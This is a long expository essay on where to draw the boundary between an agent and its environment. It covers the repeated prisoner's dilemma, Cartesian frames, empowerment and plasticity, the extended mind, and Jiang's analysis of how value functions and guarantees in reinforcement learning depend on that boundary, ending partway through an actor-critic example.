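The mouse's surroundings were ice and cheese, neither of which chooses anything. An agent's surroundings can also contain another agent, as in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

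Suppose Ann and Ben play this game over and over, and each round counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Ben plays tit-for-tat, which means that he cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever Ann did in the previous round. Ann doesn't need to know what Ben wants or believes, because this table contains everything about him that affects her score:

| Ben's move this round | If Ann cooperates | If Ann defects |
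|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | She gets 3, and Ben cooperates next | She gets 5, and Ben defects next |
| Defect | She gets 0, and Ben cooperates next | She gets 1, and Ben defects next |

Ben is now part of Ann's environment, much as the room is part of the thermostat's. A machine that followed the same table would give her the same problem. If she always cooperates, she earns 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. If she always defects, she gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. If she alternates, starting with a defection, she gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth 5/(1 − 0.81), or about 26.3. Cooperating is therefore best, and it stays best as long as each round counts for at least two-thirds as much as the one before.

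Now let's fix Ann's policy as "always cooperate" and let Ben choose. Tit-for-tat becomes one of his options. It earns him 30, while always defecting would earn him 50, so Ben is playing badly as an agent. In the first description we had no reason to ask how well he was playing, because he was part of Ann's environment.

### When the environment learns

If Ben notices his mistake and starts defecting every time, Ann's policy of always cooperating will earn her 0 from then on instead of 30, although she hasn't changed anything. Her table is out of date. If she learns this and defects as well, they each earn 10.

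An environment is *stationary* if the same rules govern it throughout. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several systems learn in a shared setting, treat the loss of this property as a central difficulty. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) also calls it the "moving target problem". *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) distinguishes the objective environment, such as the rules and payoffs of the game, from the "perspective environment" that one agent faces. The perspective environment includes the other agents' policies, so it can change while the objective environment stays fixed.

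When two learners adapt to each other, their behavior may never stabilize. Suppose a striker always shoots left, so the goalkeeper learns to dive left. The striker switches to the right, the goalkeeper follows, the striker goes back to the left, and the cycle repeats. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns of endless cycles of this kind.

A learner can ignore the problem and treat the other agents as part of a fixed environment. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the usual proofs that learning will converge then no longer apply, except in a few special settings, but the learner may still do well enough in practice. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the changes in the learner's environment come from the other agents' learning, so they aren't random noise. If Ann had understood how Ben learns,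 she might have predicted that he would start defecting.

Whether Ben's learning makes Ann's environment non-stationary also depends on how much of the past her description includes. If it includes the whole history, Ben follows one unchanging rule, like the mouse that learned where the cheese was. Tit-for-tat is easy to treat as a fixed environment because Ann only has to track one move. For a learner she might have to track hundreds, so in practice she will use a description that includes less of the past, and the rules in it will seem to change.

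### Agents as rows, environments as columns

We can avoid the question of what changes during the game by letting each side choose a complete policy at the start. Ann's policy and Ben's policy together then determine everything that happens, or at least everything we want to describe. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, represent agents and environments in this way. A Cartesian frame over a set of possible worlds W has three parts:

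C = (A, E, ·), where · takes each a in A and e in E to a world a · e in W

A is the set of the agent's options, and E is the set of the environment's. If the sets are small, we can draw the frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a world in each cell. The name "Cartesian" refers to Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world. Within a frame, the agent is likewise separate from the environment and can choose freely among its options. But we can put other frames on the same set of worlds, and these can divide the world differently.

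Here is a frame for someone who can see the weather before deciding whether to take an umbrella:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | Umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | No umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, sun |
| Carry only in sun | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, sun |

The paper by Garrabrant and colleagues covers part of a theory that Garrabrant developed in 2020. The full theory defines what an agent can do and see in terms of properties, where a property is a set of worlds, such as all the worlds with rain:

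- A property is *ensurable* if the agent has an option that makes it true whatever the environment does. In the table, this means that some row lies entirely inside the property.
- A property is *preventable* if some row lies entirely outside it.
- A property is *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable.
- A property is *observable* if, for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent also has an option that gives the same world as a₀ whenever the property holds and the same world as a₁ whenever it doesn't.

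In our frame, the person can control whether they have an umbrella, since the first row always gives an umbrella and the second never does. They can also control whether the umbrella matches the weather, using the third and fourth rows. They can't control the rain, because every row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

The rain is observable because every pair of options has a suitable combination. For example, "carry only in rain" combines "always carry" and "never carry" in the required way. If we delete the last two rows, the person can still control whether they have an umbrella, but they can no longer observe the rain. Being able to see the weather just means having these extra options, and the frame doesn't contain a sensor or a signal.

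### Turning the table on its side

To make the weather the agent, we turn the rows into columns and the columns into rows, which mathematicians call transposing the table:

| | Always carry | Never carry | Carry only in rain | Carry only in sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, rain | Umbrella, rain | No umbrella, rain |
| Sun | Umbrella, sun | No umbrella, sun | No umbrella, sun | Umbrella, sun |

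Garrabrant and colleagues call this the dual of the original frame. Every frame has a dual, so we can always swap the agent and the environment. The swap doesn't change the worlds or how they depend on the two choices.

The weather controls the rain, because it can ensure rain (its first row contains only rainy worlds) and can prevent it by choosing sun. It can't control or observe the umbrella. To observe the umbrella, the weather would need an option such as "rain if the person has an umbrella, and sun if not". Suppose we added that option, and the person chose to carry an umbrella only in sun. If they had an umbrella, it would rain, so they wouldn't have one. If they didn't have an umbrella, it would be sunny, so they would have one. No world fits both policies, so we couldn't fill in that cell of the table.

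So the swap is always possible, but the two sides needn't have the same abilities. Here the difference comes from the two policies that respond to the weather. If we remove them, the person controls only the umbrella, the weather controls only the rain, and neither observes anything that could turn out more than one way.

This contradiction is an example of a general result that no property is both observable and controllable if the environment has at least one option. Suppose some property were both, and take any column. Because the agent can control the property, one row makes it true in that column and another makes it false. Because the agent can also observe the property, there must be a row that copies the second row if the property is true and the first row if it is false. In that column, this row would have to make the property false if it was true and true if it was false, which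 is impossible.

The exception is the degenerate case in which the environment has no options. The table then has no columns, so any claim about what happens in every column is trivially true. If the agent has at least one option, every property then counts as both observable and controllable.

The same argument shows that if the agent can observe a property, each column must lie entirely inside the property or entirely outside it. Otherwise, two of the agent's options would disagree within a column, which leads to the same contradiction. The environment's choice therefore settles whether the property holds. So whatever one side can observe, the other can control, unless the property is inevitable or impossible. The reverse doesn't follow, since the person controls the umbrella but the weather can't observe it.

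These definitions give odd results in extreme cases. A bystander with only one option, in an environment that determines everything, controls nothing but "observes" every property, because there are no policies to combine. In this theory, observing something means being able to base a choice on it, and someone with no choice to make meets that requirement trivially. We would normally call such a bystander helpless and perhaps blind. Transposing the table gives an agent that can bring about any world in it but can't observe any property that is true in some of those worlds and false in others.

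Control also depends on unlikely possibilities. Suppose we add a third column to the umbrella table, in which a meteor destroyed the Earth before the person was born, so every row has the same world in that column. The person can still ensure that *if* there is no meteor, they will have an umbrella, but they can't prevent that conditional from being true, because the meteor also makes it true. They can prevent "having an umbrella" but can't ensure it. Control requires both, so the person now controls nothing.

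Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation called *assuming*, which deletes some of the environment's options. If we assume there is no meteor, the person regains control of the umbrella. This is a sensible way to use the theory, because a table that included every conceivable disaster would leave everyone without control over anything. But it means we have to decide which possibilities to take seriously before we can say what an agent controls.

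### Merging worlds

The theory also describes what happens when we leave out details. In an example from the paper, someone chooses whether to ask for chocolate, and the possible snacks are an apple, an orange or chocolate. The environment has four options: only apples are available, only oranges are, chocolate and apples are, or chocolate and oranges are. Garrabrant and colleagues then replace each snack with how much the person enjoys it, which is 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. It no longer matters which fruit is available, so pairs of columns become identical. If we keep one column from each pair, the environment has two options left: chocolate is available or it isn't.

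We can do the same with the umbrella. Suppose we care only about whether the person gets wet, which happens if it rains and they have no umbrella. "Always carry" and "carry only in rain" now have the same results, as do "never carry" and "carry only in sun", so four rows become two:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Has an umbrella if it rains | Dry | Dry |
| Has no umbrella if it rains | Wet | Dry |

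In this table, the person and the weather are in the same position. Each has one option that guarantees a dry person and another that leaves the result to the other side. If we covered the labels and transposed the table, we couldn't tell which side was the person. The original table distinguished them because the person could respond to the weather, but merging the worlds removed every sign of that ability.

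Merging worlds can also make something observable. Suppose the worlds record whether the person looked out of the window, and the person looks only if their policy depends on the weather. Then "carry only in rain" and "always carry" lead to different worlds even when it is raining, because the person looks under the first policy but not the second. The definition of observing requires those worlds to be the same, so by that definition the person can't observe the rain. If we merge worlds that differ only in whether the person looked, the rain becomes observable again. *Functors and Coarse Worlds* concludes that observability depends on the level of description as well as on the observer and the thing observed.

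Control is less fragile. If we can still state a property after merging worlds, the agent can control it if and only if it could before, because merging doesn't change which rows lie inside the property and which lie outside it. But merging may leave us unable to state some properties, such as "has an umbrella but didn't look outside".

### What a frame leaves out

A Cartesian frame lists what an agent could do, but not its objective, what it will do, or what it would be wise to do. For example, the umbrella tables don't include the person's wish to stay dry. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability and utility for later work. They expect utility to be fairly easy to add, and the snack example, where the worlds became levels of enjoyment, is a step in that direction.

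The agent and environment are easy to swap because anything, even the weather, can take the agent's place in a frame if we list options for it. To show that the weather isn't an agent in a fuller sense, we need something the frame doesn't include. Kenton and colleagues' test would work here, because it checks whether something would behave differently if its actions had different effects. If umbrellas stopped keeping people dry, the person would eventually stop carrying one, but the weather wouldn't adapt to a change in what rain does to people.

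A Cartesian frame also has to include worlds that never happen. If the person takes an umbrella, we still need the worlds where they leave it at home to describe what they control. *Category-theory-first approaches* calls it a major open problem to extend Cartesian frames to logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about things that logic already settles. For example, an agent might not yet know the answer to a long multiplication. Only one answer is possible, so it is unclear what world could represent any of the others.

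### Measuring influence in bits

An agent either controls a property in a Cartesian frame or it doesn't. The mouse on the icy floor controls nothing about its position by this standard, because it might always slip, but its choice still makes a difference. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure that comes in degrees and, like a frame, needs no objective. It treats an agent's actions as messages that the agent sends to its own sensors through the world. *Empowerment* is the most information that can get through:

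empowerment = max I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n})

Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, S_{t+n} is the sensor reading after the last of them, and I is mutual information, as before. The maximum is over all probability distributions over action sequences, so it measures how much the agent's actions *could* affect what it senses, regardless of how it actually behaves.

Suppose the mouse, which ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, makes one choice and then senses which side it is on. The formula, which doesn't take the cheese into account, gives about 0.19 bits. On a dry floor the answer would be 1 bit, and in the draught that always blows the mouse to the right it would be 0. If the ice sent the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time, the answer would again be 0.19 bits, because we could infer its choice from its position just as well.

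An effect adds to an agent's empowerment only if the agent can sense it. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive any result of this, directly or indirectly, it adds nothing to your empowerment. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) later described empowerment as measuring both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control.

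The model has three parts, the sensor, the actuator and the rest of the system, and the agent's own body belongs to the rest. Your arm lies between the command to move it and the feeling that it has moved, so it counts as part of the environment, like a door that you push. Klyubin and colleagues accept this strange result and say that the environment becomes a by-product of how sensors and actuators interact.

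In this definition, the agent chooses all n actions without reacting to anything along the way. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes this as an open-loop system and notes that Philippe Capdepuy extended the measure in 2011 to agents that respond as they go. Once each side is responding to the other, mutual information is no longer enough, because it is symmetrical. If Ann's moves and Ben's moves are related, it doesn't distinguish Ann's influence on Ben from Ben's influence on Ann. Capdepuy used *directed information* instead:

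I(X → Y) = Σᵢ I(X₁…Xᵢ ; Yᵢ | Y₁…Yᵢ₋₁)

For each step i, we measure how much X's moves so far help predict Y's next move, beyond what we could predict from Y's own past, and then add up the results.

### Plasticity and empowerment

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define an agent as any function from histories of actions and observations to probabilities over its next action. They define an environment as any function from the same histories to probabilities over the next observation. The definitions differ only in the names of the symbols, so exchanging "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. They use this symmetry to measure influence in both directions.

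The paper defines two quantities. Write A for the agent's actions during some period and O for its observations during some period:

empowerment = max I(A → O), over a set of possible agents

plasticity = max I(O → A), over a set of possible environments

Empowerment is how much the agent's actions can affect what it observes, and plasticity is how much its observations can affect what it does. The actions and observations can come from different periods, so we can ask, for example, how much the first week's observations affected the second week's actions. To allow this, Abel and colleagues generalise directed information. They subtract the effect of anything in the first sequence before its period began, since an earlier event might have influenced both sequences. If the set of agents or environments being considered has only one member, there is nothing to maximise, and the quantity measures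 the influence that actually occurs.

Let's go back to Ann and Ben, with Ben playing tit-for-tat again, and suppose that Ann tosses a fair coin to decide each of ten moves. Ben's first move is always to cooperate, and each of his other nine moves copies one of Ann's coin tosses. Nine bits therefore pass from Ann to Ben. Nothing passes back, because the coin ignores what Ben does:

| | Empowerment | Plasticity |
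|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 bits | 0 bits |
| Ben | 0 bits | 9 bits |

Ann's empowerment equals Ben's plasticity, and vice versa. Abel and colleagues prove that this holds for any agent and environment, which is why they call plasticity the mirror of empowerment. In their poker example, a player with more chips can make more kinds of bet, and so has more ways to influence the other player, who then has more kinds of bet to respond to.

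The mirror result is very nearly true by definition, because both quantities measure the same flow of information from opposite sides. It still implies that no agent can be empowered in an environment that doesn't respond to its actions, however well designed the agent is. But the result isn't evidence that either quantity is the right measure of what we mean by power or adaptability.

The other main result is a limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity, so an agent that reaches the limit on one must have zero of the other. The information flowing from A to O and the information flowing from O to A add up to the total mutual information between the two sequences, which can't be more than either sequence could carry by itself. In ten rounds with two possible moves, each player's moves can carry at most 10 bits, so Ann's empowerment and plasticity over those rounds can't add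 up to more than 10 bits.

Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the room at the far left, the lever does nothing and a random process controls the light. At the far right, the lever controls the light completely. The rooms in between mix the two. The mouse has the most influence at the right-hand end, where it can't learn anything about the random process, and none at the left-hand end, where it can learn the most. But the left-hand room gives the mouse only the opportunity to be plastic, because a mouse that behaved the same way whatever the light did would have no plasticity in any room.

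The paper calls this a tension and suggests that designers of agents will have to balance the two. The limit applies only when both quantities cover the same pair of periods, so an agent could alternate between times of learning and times of acting. It is also only an upper limit, so if Ann and Ben each started to respond a little more to the other, both of Ann's quantities could rise together without coming near 10 bits. The paper's claim that an agent's plasticity strictly determines what empowerment it can achieve therefore seems too strong.

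### Does influence make an agent?

Abel and colleagues tentatively suggest that a system is an agent if and only if both its plasticity and its empowerment are above zero. This would exclude a rock that nothing affects and a machine whose outputs don't depend on its inputs. But it has awkward consequences for systems that don't behave randomly.

The paper points out that every agent has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, because each observation follows with certainty from what has already happened and so adds nothing to what the agent's past actions tell us. By the mirror result, any single agent with a deterministic policy has zero empowerment. A chess program that always makes the same move in the same position would have no empowerment on this measure, even if it won every game.

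A thermostat that works perfectly has the same problem, because its readings so far fully determine what it does. If its switch sometimes sticks at random, information about the sticking passes into the room's temperature, and the thermostat's empowerment rises above zero. If random draughts also affect its readings, the faulty thermostat is an agent and the perfect one isn't. We can avoid this by taking the maximum over a set of possible thermostats, as the general definition allows, but then the answer depends on which thermostats we include, just as control in a Cartesian frame depends on which rows we list.

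The mirror result raises another problem for the suggestion. The thermostat's empowerment is the room's plasticity, and its plasticity is the room's empowerment, so if both are above zero for the thermostat, they are above zero for the room too. The criterion can therefore never be true of one side and false of the other when it is applied to one particular agent and its environment. That seems right for Ann and Ben once both are learning and sometimes acting at random, but it also means that if the thermostat is an agent, so is the room.

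## Where can the boundary be drawn, and what changes when it moves?

With Ann and Ben, we swapped agent and environment but left the line between them in place. We can also move the line. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* uses the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person wielding a stick, taken from an essay on Bohr by O. Klein. The stick can count as part of what the person acts and observes with, depending on what they are doing. Someone tapping their way across a dark room feels the floor at the far end of the stick, so it is natural to treat the stick as part of the person. If they stop and run a hand along the stick to check for cracks, it is part of their environment.

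Bohr thought about such divisions in quantum physics too. Bitbol and Osnaghi (2013) explain in *Bohr's Complementarity and Kant's Epistemology* that, in his view, a measuring instrument can't do its job if the whole of it also belongs to the quantum description of what it measures. The physicist therefore has to make a "cut" somewhere between the instrument and the object. The stick is an easier case because we can describe the person, the stick and the floor all at once. But to say that one of them is observing another, we need to draw a line.

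### Tools and notebooks

One way to draw the boundary is by what a thing does for the person, regardless of where it is. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) applies this idea to thinking. In the video game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps, and they can turn a shape in their heads or press a button to turn it on the screen. A quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the head and about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, so turning it on the screen replaces some of the turning they would otherwise do in their heads. If a brain implant did the same work, we would probably call it thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently. Its being outside the skull can't be the reason, because whether that matters is the point in dispute.

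Their other example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she thought about it. They think that saying Otto only believed the address was in the notebook would add a needless step to every explanation of what he does.

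Clark and Chalmers also point out that removing the external part of such a system makes the person do worse, as losing part of the brain would. That can't be enough by itself, since the person in the dark room would also do worse without the floor. For beliefs, they add stricter conditions. When the notebook is relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it, he can easily get at the information in it, and he trusts that information automatically. He also endorsed the information when he wrote it down, though they are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. A guidebook he consulted once would not qualify. They accept that some cases have no definite answer and that others depend on which standards are applied.

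The philosopher Brie Gertler rejects this proposal but agrees that the dispute isn't merely verbal, because both sides take the boundary to mark out the self. Clark and Chalmers suggest, for instance, that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Stealing Otto's notebook could be such a case. Someone designing a learning program usually needs the boundary for a different purpose, to specify what the program has to learn to control.

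### The limit of control

In *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on systems that learn from reward, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This rule usually puts the boundary well inside the body. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, they conclude that a robot's motors, mechanical linkages and sensors, and an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs, should usually count as environment.

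The rule concerns control, so what the agent knows doesn't affect where the boundary falls. An agent may know everything about its environment and still face a hard problem, just as we may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

The reward is also outside the agent, even if a circuit inside the robot calculates it, because the reward defines the agent's task. Suppose we score a thermostat by how close it keeps the room to 20 degrees. If the thermostat could set its own score, it could give itself the maximum in a freezing room, and the score would no longer define a task.

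Other textbooks draw the line further out. *Agents and Environments* describes an agent as a body together with a controller that receives its information from the body. The two descriptions are compatible, since the first book's "agent" is roughly the second's "controller". Someone building a whole robot has reason to treat the motors as part of the agent, but someone writing the program that drives them has reason to treat them as part of the environment.

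Driving is a harder case. A driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of where to go. Sutton and Barto ask, as an exercise, whether there is a fundamental reason to prefer one of these or whether the choice is free.

If an agent includes only what it can change arbitrarily, a car's tyres are outside the agent, because the force on them depends on the engine and the road as well as on the driver. But the driver can't move the pedals arbitrarily either, since a leg may cramp and tired muscles don't always twitch as they should. Applied strictly, the rule leaves only the choice itself inside the agent. The same happens with a thermostat. Its heater is outside because it can break, and if the switch sometimes sticks, the switch is outside too.

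We can stop this by treating the action as a command. A driver is free to *decide* on any destination, even if the road turns out to be closed, and is just as free to decide to press the brake. Every level has a free choice of this kind. So once we have picked a level, we can use the rule to work out which side of the line the car, the road and the driver's legs are on, but we can't use it to pick the level. Sutton and Barto seem to accept this, writing that the boundary can be in different places for different purposes, and that in practice we fix it by selecting particular states, actions and rewards.

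Two of their examples show how the boundary depends on the agent's purpose. In a bioreactor, a vat of bacteria that makes useful chemicals, the agent might choose a target temperature and leave the heating to separate control systems. Our thermostat would then be part of the environment. To move a robot arm quickly and smoothly, the agent has to control the motors directly, so its actions might be the voltages applied to them.

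The rule gives a stranger answer for memory. Otto can write any address he likes in his notebook, but Inga can't make herself believe that the museum is on 51st Street by deciding to. If we take the rule literally, her memory is further outside her than his notebook is outside him. The same problem arises for a learning program, which can't choose its learned numbers at will because its training procedure sets them. The sensible reading is that the rule applies only to what an agent's choices act on, not to what the agent uses to make them. But then we need another way to tell what an agent uses to make its choices, which was the question about Otto's notebook.

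### One algorithm, two value functions

If the boundary depends on our purposes, we need to know which results depend on it too. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a video game program that receives an image of the screen and estimates how good each possible move is. Because the image is large, programmers commonly shrink it before passing it to the program's neural network. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment, so that the agent receives small images, or as part of the agent, so that it receives large ones.

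The computer does the same thing in either case. Many learning algorithms use the images only to calculate each candidate function's predictions, and those predictions are the same wherever we draw the boundary. Jiang calls such algorithms *boundary-invariant*.

Moving the boundary does change what the program is supposed to learn. The optimal value function, written Q\*, gives the total reward the agent can expect if it makes a certain move in a certain state and plays as well as possible afterward, with later rewards usually counting for less. Suppose two large images differ only in one pixel, which shows whether a missile is about to hit the player. Shrinking them may produce the same small image. Q\* can give a move different values in the two states if the agent receives the large images, but only one value if it receives the small image, because the two states are then one. We therefore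 have to say where the boundary is before we can judge whether the program has learned Q\*.

Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B. The only possible action earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The program has only one candidate function, which predicts 0.5 in both situations. If we put the boundary where A and B look the same, they become a single situation in which the action earns 1 half the time, so 0.5 is exactly the right prediction. If we keep A and B apart, the right predictions are 1 and 0, so 0.5 is wrong in both.

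A standard theorem guarantees that the policy the program learns will do reasonably well:

average reward ≥ v\* − 2√[C(ε + ε_approx)]

Here v\* is the average reward of the best policy. C measures how well the training data cover the possible actions, and is 1 when there is only one action. ε is the error from limited data, and we can set it to zero. ε_approx is the average squared difference between the true expected reward and the closest function available to the program.

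| | A and B merged | A and B kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| True expected reward | 0.5 | 1 in A, 0 in B |
| Average squared error of predicting 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Guaranteed average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5 |
| Actual average reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two guarantees are consistent, since an average of 0.5 is also above −0.5. But the second is useless, because the reward is never below 0. We have lost the whole guarantee by describing the problem differently, even though the program and its results are the same.

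### What depends on the boundary

With only one action, the program can't do well or badly. To see what else changes, suppose we add a second button. The left button earns 1 in situation A and 0 in B, and the right button earns 0 in A and 1 in B. An agent that can tell A from B can always earn 1 by pressing left in A and right in B. An agent that can't tell them apart earns 0.5 on average whatever it does.

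Jiang lists the standard quantities that depend on the boundary. The table gives values for the main ones in our two-button game, followed by one quantity that doesn't depend on the boundary.

| Quantity | A and B merged | A and B kept apart | Depends on the boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal value of pressing left | 0.5 | 1 in A, 0 in B | Yes |
| Optimal policy | Every policy is equally good | Left in A, right in B | Yes |
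| Average reward of the optimal policy | 0.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Bellman error of predicting 0.5 throughout (squared) | 0 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Average reward of always pressing left | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

The Bellman error measures how far a value function is from being consistent with itself. It is the gap between the value assigned to a move and that move's target, which is the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best next move. Our game ends after one move, so the error is just the gap between the prediction and the expected reward. The update rules used to calculate the target also depend on the boundary. So does the value function of any particular policy, because it assigns a value to each *state* and the boundary determines what the states are.

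Unlike the other rows, the last one can be measured without referring to states. We can run a fixed policy many times from the usual starting conditions and average the scores. This assumes that we can express the policy with the boundary in either place. For example, any policy for small images is also a policy for large ones, since we can shrink the large images first, but a policy that responds to a single pixel of a large image has no counterpart if the agent receives only small images.

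The list explains why no amount of data is enough to learn the Bellman error of a function in examples that Sutton and Barto constructed. Jiang regards this as obvious. The data are the same wherever we draw the boundary, so they can't determine a quantity that is 0 with one boundary and 0.25 with another.

### Can data show whether a theory applies?

Jiang's Proposition 10 extends this point to the assumptions behind theorems. Many guarantees require *realizability*, meaning that the true value function is among the program's candidates. The proposition shows that we sometimes can't find out whether realizability holds, however much data we collect.

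The proof uses a very large number of situations, one action, and one candidate function that always predicts 0.5. In one world, a fresh toss of a fair coin decides the reward each time a situation occurs. In the other, a coin toss fixed each situation's reward in advance, so the same situation always gives the same reward. The candidate function is exactly right in the first world but has an average squared error of 0.25 in the second.

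We can tell the two worlds apart only if we see the same situation twice, because without a repeat the rewards look like independent coin tosses in both. With a million equally likely situations and 100 observations, the chance of any repeat is about 1 in 200. For any amount of data, we can make the number of situations large enough that no method does noticeably better than guessing.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* cites Proposition 10 to show that quantities such as the optimal policy depend on the boundary. That conclusion is correct, but it follows from the list above, while the proposition is about what we can check from data. The two are closely related, since the first world resembles our game with A and B merged and the second resembles it with them separate.

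We could solve the problem by returning to an earlier situation and trying again, which is often possible in a simulator. But we would first have to decide what counts as the same situation. If we copy the simulator's entire memory, we also copy the state of its random number generator, so the same action always has the same result. If we instead repeat the moves that led to a certain series of images, the random events may turn out differently. Both methods are reasonable, but they put the boundary in different places.

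### A guarantee that survives the move

Jiang also shows how to prove guarantees that don't depend on where the boundary is drawn. The proofs refer to states only through the predictions that the candidate functions make for them, and use only averages over situations that would arise naturally. Moving the boundary changes neither the predictions nor the averages, so it can't change a guarantee built from them.

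Realizability requires a function that is right in every state. Jiang replaces it with two weaker conditions on some candidate function f\*:

- Whenever the program follows a policy based on one of its candidate functions, the average prediction of f\* equals the average reward.
- In the training data, any other candidate's average squared error exceeds that of f\* by exactly the average squared distance between the two functions.

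The constant 0.5 in Jiang's first example meets both conditions, whether or not we merge A and B. The first holds because the average reward is 0.5, and the second because there are no other candidates. The new theorem guarantees that the program's average reward is at least what it would get by following f\*, minus 2√(Cε). Since ε is zero here, the guaranteed average reward is at least 0.5 with either boundary.

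Learning can fail without the second condition. Suppose situations A and B both always yield 0.5. One candidate predicts 1 in A and 0 in B, and another predicts 0.6 in both. The first candidate's average prediction is right, but its average squared error is 0.25, while the second's is 0.01. A program that minimises squared error will choose the second, even though its average prediction is wrong.

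The same approach works for games with many moves. Jiang applies it to *fitted Q-iteration*, an algorithm that improves its estimates in rounds. Each round fits a new function to the reward from a move plus the previous function's value for the best next move. The classical theory assumes that the exact result of every update is among the candidates. Jiang requires only that some candidate has the right averages and that a counterpart of the second condition holds. Under these assumptions, Jiang proves that the final policy's shortfall depends on the fitting error in each round and on a term that shrinks as the rounds continue.

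The guarantee only compares the program with the policy that f\* recommends, which may be much worse than the best policy for an agent that sees more. It also gives no assurance about any single state, since f\* could be too high in one and too low in another. I think these limits are acceptable when nobody can say which states are the real ones, but the guarantee would be of little use to someone who needs to know whether a program will behave well in a particular emergency.

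### When the expert sees more than the learner

A program can also learn by imitating an expert, but this can fail badly if the expert and the learner have different boundaries, as Jiang shows in Proposition 9. For example, suppose a player first crosses a river by a bridge or a tunnel. At the end, a hidden coin lands heads or tails, and the player wins by calling it correctly. The coin lands heads 90% of the time if the player took the bridge and 50% of the time if the player took the tunnel.

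A player who can't see the coin should take the bridge and call heads, which wins 90% of the time. Suppose the expert's boundary is further out, so the expert can see the coin before calling it. The expert wins every time by either route and has no reason to prefer the bridge. If the expert happens to use the tunnel, a learner who copies the route but can't see the coin will win only half the time.

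Some imitation methods give more weight to demonstrations that earned higher rewards, and researchers had believed this would deal with experts whose policies the learner can't reproduce. The weighting doesn't help here, because every demonstration ends in a win. The example is extreme, and an expert who happened to choose the bridge would still be worth copying, but nothing in the expert's own problem makes that choice more likely.

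Experts of this kind exist. In 2014, Xiaoxiao Guo and others trained neural networks to imitate a planner that tries out many possible futures from the current state of a game. A convenient way to try out these futures is to copy the simulator's memory, which may include its random number generator. If it does, the planner can choose its move based on how chance events will turn out. The network that imitates it receives only what is on the screen.

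Any problem with chance events can be redescribed in this way if we imagine that nature draws all the random numbers at the start and stores them in a hidden part of the state. Everything after that follows with certainty. Jiang calls the corresponding line "boundary 0". Simpler learning algorithms exist for environments without chance, but if we used them on a problem redescribed this way, their target would be the value function of an agent that knows every random event in advance. A program that can't see the random numbers is unlikely to be able to represent that function.

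### Saying where the boundary is

We have to say whether the step that shrinks the images is part of a program to claim that the program plays optimally, but not to report that it scores 400 points a game. The program may make the best possible use of the small images and still lose to a player who can see every pixel. Likewise, whether a thermostat is at fault when a broken heater leaves the room cold depends on whether we count the heater as part of the thermostat, though the room is cold either way.

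Claims about the best policy are as definite as any others once we specify the boundary. Jiang doesn't recommend giving up such claims, and points out that theories tied to a boundary rest on stronger assumptions, which makes the theories easier to work with mathematically. The labels in Kenton and colleagues' causal graphs need similar care because they depend on which variables we include.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) follows this practice when it compares how much computational work different agents do. Each comparison fixes the system boundary, along with the goal, the storage capacity and the rules for counting work and handling external inputs. Otherwise, one agent could appear to need less work than another only because its stored results were counted as part of the environment.

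## What happens when agents contain other agents?

One agent's boundary can also lie inside another's. Many descriptions treat both a company and its employees as agents. For each employee, the other employees are part of the environment, but if we draw the boundary around the whole company, they are all inside the agent. The parts of an agent may have different aims from the whole. In one common design for learning programs, for example, no part has the aim that the whole appears to have.

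### An actor and a critic

Some reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an *actor* that chooses what to do and a *critic* that estimates how much reward each choice will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version that makes a single choice, using six variables:

- Q is the critic's list of scores, one for each action.
- A is the action that the actor picks on the critic's advice.
- S is the state that results from the action.
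- R is the reward, which depends on the state.
- Y = Q(A) is the score that the critic gave to the chosen action.
- W = −(R − Y)² is zero if that score matches the reward and negative otherwise.

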